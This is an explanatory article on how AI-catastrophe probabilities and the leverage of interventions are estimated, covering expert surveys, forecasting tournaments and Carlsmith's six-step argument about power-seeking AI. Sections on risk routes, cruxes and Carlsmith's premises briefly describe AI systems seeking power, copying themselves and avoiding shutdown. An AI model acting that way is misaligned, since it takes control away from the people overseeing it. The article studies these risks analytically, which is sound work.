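# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe and how much interventions would reduce it

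## What is being estimated, and why is there no accepted method?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters ranging from a cyberattack that cripples one city's hospitals to human extinction. Researchers, companies and governments try to estimate these risks to guide their decisions. A regulator considering whether to restrict an AI model, or a foundation choosing between two research grants, needs some idea of how likely the harm is and how much its action would reduce that likelihood.

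Those are separate quantities. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that a stated harm happens by a stated date. Leverage is the change in that probability that an intervention causes, whether the intervention is a law, a safety technique or a grant:

leverage = P(catastrophe without the intervention) − P(catastrophe with the intervention)

A treaty that cut a 10% risk to 9% would reduce it by one percentage point in absolute terms and by 10% in relative terms. Some researchers measure small effects in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A reduction of one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms.

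The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.1% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, so he is treating the reduction as absolute (0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms). A relative reduction of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save about 820,000 lives in expectation. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that with stakes this large, even a tiny reduction in risk could plausibly have very high expected value, which is why people argue over such small numbers.

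Leverage can be low even when the probability is high. If no available action would change a 30% risk, leverage is zero, whereas a cheap fix that halved a 1% risk would remove 5,000 microdooms. Leverage is also harder to observe, because it is the difference between two futures, at most one of which will happen.

Public debate is mostly about the probability of catastrophe, informally called P(doom), rather than how much interventions would reduce it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This estimate specifies both an event and a deadline. Harford also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

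### How large is a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophe". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets it at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses one threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion and another of 10% of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses examples such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites another proposal of ten million deaths or $10 trillion.

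Ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, some 16 million times the lowest death toll in that list. The forecasting panel's median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and the larger one a chance of between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. The panel was less alarmed than Hubinger, even though 62% is higher than Hubinger's 10%, because the 62% is for the smaller event.

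Existential catastrophe is also broader than extinction. The usual definition of existential risk, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so a collapse without recovery qualifies even if people survive it. Time spans matter as much as thresholds, since a constant risk of 10% per decade amounts to about 55% over 75 years. Definitions also differ in how directly AI must cause the harm. SB 53 covers harm to which a model would "materially contribute", whereas the panel's larger event had to be directly caused by AI.

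### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Even after a forecaster has fixed the harm and the date, the meaning of "5%" depends on how probability is interpreted. To a frequentist, a probability is how often an event occurs over many repetitions, which is how an insurer prices house fires. A Bayesian treats it as a degree of belief, starting with a prior (the belief held before seeing the evidence) and revising it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that human extinction has never happened and so has no relative frequency to measure. They report that almost everyone in the field accepts the Bayesian reading. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly argues that long-run frequencies often do not apply where events are rare and knowledge keeps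 changing.

The Bayesian reading makes it possible to give a number, but that number depends partly on a prior. Plentiful data soon outweighs the prior, but when evidence is sparse the prior strongly influences the estimate, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Two people with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same facts and still reach very different estimates.

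A single percentage can also hide what kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness. Studying a die whose odds are already known, for example, will not help predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so research can reduce it. One forecaster might think AI development resembles a throw of dice with a 5% chance of disaster, while another is 95% sure that the technology is harmless and gives a 5% chance that it is lethal. Both report 5%, but a decisive experiment would move the second forecaster's estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100% and leave the first's unchanged. Much of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot even list all the possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities, because nobody has yet thought of many of them.

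Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a reference class of similar past cases. This works fairly well for natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. AI is absent from that record, so analysts have to choose other cases to compare it with. Their starting estimate will be near zero if they choose earlier inventions, but much higher if they choose the arrival of a more capable species. Even analysts who use the same method can reach very different numbers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses causes a pandemic, which came from the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

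### Why a one-off event defeats checking

People trust weather forecasts because anyone can check their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Individual forecasts can be graded with a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

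The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such scores to find superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. Harford summarizes his method as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a good way to test forecasts of human extinction. Even if we waited a long time and nothing happened, we would learn very little, as a small calculation shows.

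Let one forecaster put the risk at 1% per decade and another at 10%. A decade without catastrophe had a probability of 0.99 on the first view and 0.90 on the second, so it favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer who began evenly split between them would now be about 52% on the side of the lower figure. Independent trials multiply, so *n* quiet decades favour it by 1.1 to the power *n*. To reach odds of 20 to 1:

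*n* = ln 20 / ln 1.1 ≈ 31.4

That means 32 trials, or 320 years, during which AI and its surroundings would have to stay similar enough for each decade to count as a repeat of the last. An insurer can get 32 trials by observing 32 similar factories for a year, but there is only one human civilisation to observe, and no more trials would be possible after an existential catastrophe.

The Brier score is no better at telling these forecasts apart. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and the 10% forecast scores 0.01. A single answer of 50% on any ordinary yes-or-no question adds 0.25, about 25 times the gap between them. Any gap we could observe would also favor the lower forecast, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if everyone died. A forecaster who answered "zero" to every question about extinction would therefore have a perfect record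 whenever anyone could check it.

Beard and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting other questions can stand in for a track record on AI catastrophe. They note that superforecasters' success fell off significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and they see no obvious way to tell how accuracy about near-term AI milestones relates to accuracy about the long run. Tetlock himself shares some of this doubt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of actionable forecasts in this domain, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

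### What the reviews of methods concluded

Two reviews have compared the available methods. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel published the earlier one, *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, in 2013. They complained that commissions and researchers had called the risk of extinction high without using any rigorous method, and they assessed seven methods.

Tonn and Stiefel assessed four established methods for estimating the risk of human extinction and added three newer ideas. In simple elicitation, a person considers the question and gives a number. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the assessor splits the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates each. In evidential reasoning, the assessor judges how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction and can leave the rest uncommitted, for example 30% for survival, 10% against and 60% undecided. Bayesian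 networks link causes and effects in a diagram with conditional probabilities. The three newer ideas were scanning existing knowledge for influences on the causes of extinction, using written extinction scenarios as anchors for a judgement, and computing over very large numbers of possible worlds. The criteria for comparing the methods included effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts, who would then give an overall judgement.

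Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten estimation methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what nobody knows. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply the method, and utility is how much the results help with policy.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
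|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Infer the risk from general premises, such as our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extend the record of past or smaller events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Trace a failure back through "and" and "or" steps | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
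| Adapted large-scale models | Rework existing climate or epidemic models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person gives a number | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's numbers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Give better judges more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Train experts, share reasons, let them revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
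| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

They found that no method was best overall and concluded that the choice should depend on a team's resources and the estimate's purpose. They disagreed with Tonn and Stiefel about showing one panel the results of every method, because they thought this would blur useful differences between approaches and introduce bias.

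The finding was worse for AI, where all of the sources in their collection relied at least partly on subjective opinion and the main method was simply to average opinions. They recommended replacing loose surveys with structured expert elicitation such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They also asked researchers to report confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and to stop repeating poor estimates when better ones exist.

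Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied the same year and summarised his reply in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He argued that the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity, so nobody can estimate it without studying what happens after the event. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war, for example, does not give the chance that civilisation collapses. Baum found that most of the studies in the Beard review stopped at the event, so they had not measured existential catastrophe as the review defined it. He also noticed that the methods rated as giving better results tend to be harder to use, as the table shows. Finally, he questioned how often anyone needs the probability, since an action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size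 of the risk.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought the field could easily improve on both sides of it. They also stressed, as Rowe and Beard had in an earlier paper, that the kind of estimate needed depends on the context. Weighing the costs and benefits of a measure requires an accurate probability. Ranking two dangers requires knowing only which is more likely, and getting different groups to work together may require only an upper or lower bound that they all accept.

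### Why no method has won acceptance

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already directs developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, without defining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

There is no accepted method largely because there is no base rate and no feedback. Flood modellers can check their models against flood records, but nobody can validate a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes that have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when the inputs change but does not show whether the model is accurate.

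The technology also changes while people study it. New capabilities can shift the odds suddenly, and attackers and defenders adapt to each other from month to month, so evidence about last year's systems may be a poor guide to next year's. Experts disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe as well. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three proposed routes to global catastrophe: people using AI in war, AI speeding up other dangerous sciences, and humans losing control of a system more capable than they are. Someone who considers the third route impossible and someone who considers it the main danger will not resolve their disagreement by refining a shared estimate, because they disagree about which routes the estimate should include.

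Finally, the outcome depends on how people respond to the forecast. Rowe and Beard note that overestimating the risk of a catastrophe is likely to prompt greater efforts against it, which then make it less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2040, and governments believe her and take measures that cut the risk to 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, that will look like evidence against her forecast, even though she assumed that governments would do nothing new. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep working against the risk about as hard as they were at the time of the estimate. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates the danger. A forecaster who would rather predict the response has to estimate how likely it is and how much it would lower the risk, so she needs an estimate of leverage before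 she can estimate the probability of catastrophe.

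## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments show?

Researchers usually estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by asking people, because nobody can look it up. Some send a short questionnaire to thousands of AI specialists, while others pay a few dozen people to debate the question for weeks. Both methods collect opinions from people who differ in what they know, how long they have thought about it and whether they had any reason to be accurate.

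### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results.

The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the basic version, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans. The median answer was 5%. The second version named "human inability to control" advanced AI as the cause of the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The third added a limit of 100 years to the basic wording, and the median was again 5%.

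As a group, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI advances of any kind. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent contradicted herself, since each saw only one version of the question. Wording also affected answers about timing. Researchers gave very different dates for "high level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", as AI Impacts noted when it released the results.

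The mean answer to the basic question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The median describes the typical researcher, but someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives every estimate equal weight.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with answers to nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, so the comparison mostly shows how much the estimates depend on who answers.

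The format of the answer can have a much larger effect. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the public how likely human extinction was from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. They gave another group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was nearly six orders of magnitude lower, at less than one in ten million. In the *FAQ* on its survey, AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers made the same kind of error, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably have rounded to 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

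Critics have also questioned who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people already worried about extinction did not produce the headline figure.

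That reply addresses self-selection better than it addresses Dietterich's complaint about framing. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, the question may have influenced the number more than expertise did.

Researchers appear less alarmed in other surveys. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 3% named existential risk when asked to describe their biggest worry in their own words. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted answered the University College London poll, compared with 15% for its own survey.

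Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold this view with almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

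### A tournament that rewards accuracy

Researchers who answer Grace's survey spend about 15 minutes on it, and their payment does not depend on being right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted more effort and better incentives when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity.

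The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own and later worked in teams, where they exchanged arguments, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. FRI offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The tournament could grade short-run questions with an ordinary scoring rule, but waiting until 2100 to pay the winners of a question about extinction was impractical. For such questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting other forecasters' answers. Suppose the penalty is (*r* − *m*)², where *r* is her prediction and *m* is the median answer of another group. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects *m* to have. If she thinks the others are careful and well informed, she can best predict their answer by carefully estimating the risk herself, which gives her a reason to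 do so.

However, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% and expects the others to say 2% will do best by predicting 2%, so organisers need to collect her own estimate separately. The method also cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. If forecasters had all moved towards 5% because they had read the same list, they would still have scored very well.

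FRI had some evidence that people who are good at predicting others are also more accurate on short-run questions. Nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The best fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring were less worried than the rest, with a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The medians for the full groups were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
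|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction. Opinions differed even more within the groups. Superforecasters' answers on extinction were many orders of magnitude apart, and some answered zero. Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

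The groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. This may be partly because they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. FRI suggests that they also saw AI as underfunded and so expected extra money to achieve more there. When FRI asked them at the end of the tournament how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody were already spending anything on these threats, they gave the most to nuclear risk.

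### Can a track record pick the right group?

If one group had proved more accurate on short-run questions, decision-makers would have a reason to trust its long-run estimates too. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

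| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

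Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities have average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The four results are part of one trend, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests, but forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

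The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, where the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI only because they expect more from technology in general.

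Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored the formulas. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to suggest a small lead over the no-change formula but not over the trend formula.

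FRI then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe than the others.

The two groups were equally accurate on questions about topics such as hydrogen prices and test scores, so the most obvious way to choose between 0.38% and 3%, trusting the group with the better record, is not available. Their equal records do not justify averaging the two estimates either, because the groups may still differ in how well they judge the risk of extinction. The test was also fairly weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and all the questions resolved within about three years. Another batch will resolve in 2030.

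The AI experts underestimated AI progress less, but FRI's next project suggests that the two sides don't disagree about the danger mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If so, the experts' better record on AI progress is not a good reason to prefer their estimates of the danger.

### Why the two sides stay apart

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

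Over eight weeks, the participants read, exchanged arguments and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which billions of people lived on under the permanent control of AI.

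| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Persuasion does not seem to have been the main cause, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

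The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

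The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included milder disasters, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

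This disagreement reflected different choices of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

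FRI asked both sides to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. It gives an example of how to measure one. A participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers have to average out to her present view:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

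At least half of each group had a crux roughly that informative, but the two groups' cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants would respond mainly to news about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies or to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would respond much to near-term economic effects.

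The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and the concerned group would be reassured if the tests found no such abilities. FRI calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

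Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division in a larger sample of 111 AI specialists, about 10% of those contacted. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. Even so, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

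Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

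The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change of opinion. The sceptics in FRI's project spent 80 hours on the arguments and remained sceptical.

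### The latest panel

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported an early forecast in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, so the median expert had not expected a solution so soon.

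Some of the panel's percentages are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) originally reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, and their average answer was 23%. A forecaster could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". FRI changed the wording after readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

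The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They were also asked for the probability if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing systems that match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians when they assumed neither scenario.

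| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the rapid scenario (bottom row) may deserve more weight than the experts gave it. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

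The unconditional median of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% median that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 for much the same event, even though AI has advanced faster than most people expected. Experts may have become less worried, but FRI also asked different experts, and the medians alone can't be used to separate the two effects.

For the panel's smaller event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median forecast was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031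 and 31% by 2035. These forecasts can therefore be checked much sooner than the ones about 10% of humanity dying.

Wave 9 still has the panel's most recent forecasts about catastrophe, because the next wave was about benefits such as longer lives. The Forecasting Research Institute describes that later wave in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

FRI has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models for a similar catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the human experts' figures. An AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark that July, which is some reason to take these forecasts seriously, though the doubts about track records apply to them too.

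### Using considered opinion

These numbers measure what people believe after some thought. AI Impacts makes a modest case for using them. The surveys disproved the claim, common before they were run, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even if nobody states it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

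A rough opinion is enough for some decisions. Several of FRI's sceptics found their own low estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Part of the case against relying on surveys and tournaments is that averaging people's answers does not reduce an error they all share. It does reduce independent errors. If each of *n* people makes an independent error of typical size σ, the error in their average is about σ/√*n*, which for 2,778 respondents is a reduction by a factor of about 53. The tournament showed both effects. Combining forecasts improved accuracy overall, but both groups were still too pessimistic about all four AI results. Opinions about AI risk are also far from independent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers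 would change their minds.

This disagreement matters when comparing the costs of interventions. If a treaty halved the probability of existential catastrophe, it would remove 100,000 microdooms by the concerned group's final estimate of 20%, but only 600 by the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. The halving is also an assumption, because the surveys and tournaments did not include questions about the effect of a treaty. Respondents have already allowed for some future laws and safety work in their answers, and we cannot tell from a single percentage which ones they included or how much difference they expect them to make.

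## Can the probability be built up from a chain of steps?

A forecaster who finds the probability of catastrophe too big a question to answer in one go can split it up. She lists the steps that lead to the catastrophe, estimates how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Engineers use this rule in fault trees and event trees. It is a theorem of probability, so any error in the estimate must come from the choice of steps or the probabilities assigned to them.

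A chain can show where people disagree. For example, the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive, so most of their dispute must be about the later steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for AI covers one route to disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that then take power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that this causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument is about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. He calls a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways people did not intend.

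| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
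| 4. Damage: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found alignment difficulty especially hard to judge. With current methods, developers cannot directly set or inspect a system's goals, but training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment. He put the probability of disempowerment at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human power, and people would have a chance to respond in between.

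The total changes in proportion to each input. Someone who thinks alignment is harder and raises that premise from 40% to 70% gets a total of 9.0%. If she is also 95% sure that APS systems will be feasible, she gets 13.1%. Someone who instead halves the premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment gets 1.3%. These last two totals differ by a factor of ten, though neither person holds an extreme view about the steps they changed. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

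In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six original numbers in place, so readers cannot tell which steps he changed his mind about. Raising the two 40% premises to 57% would have been enough to bring the total above 10%.

### Does a long chain push the answer down?

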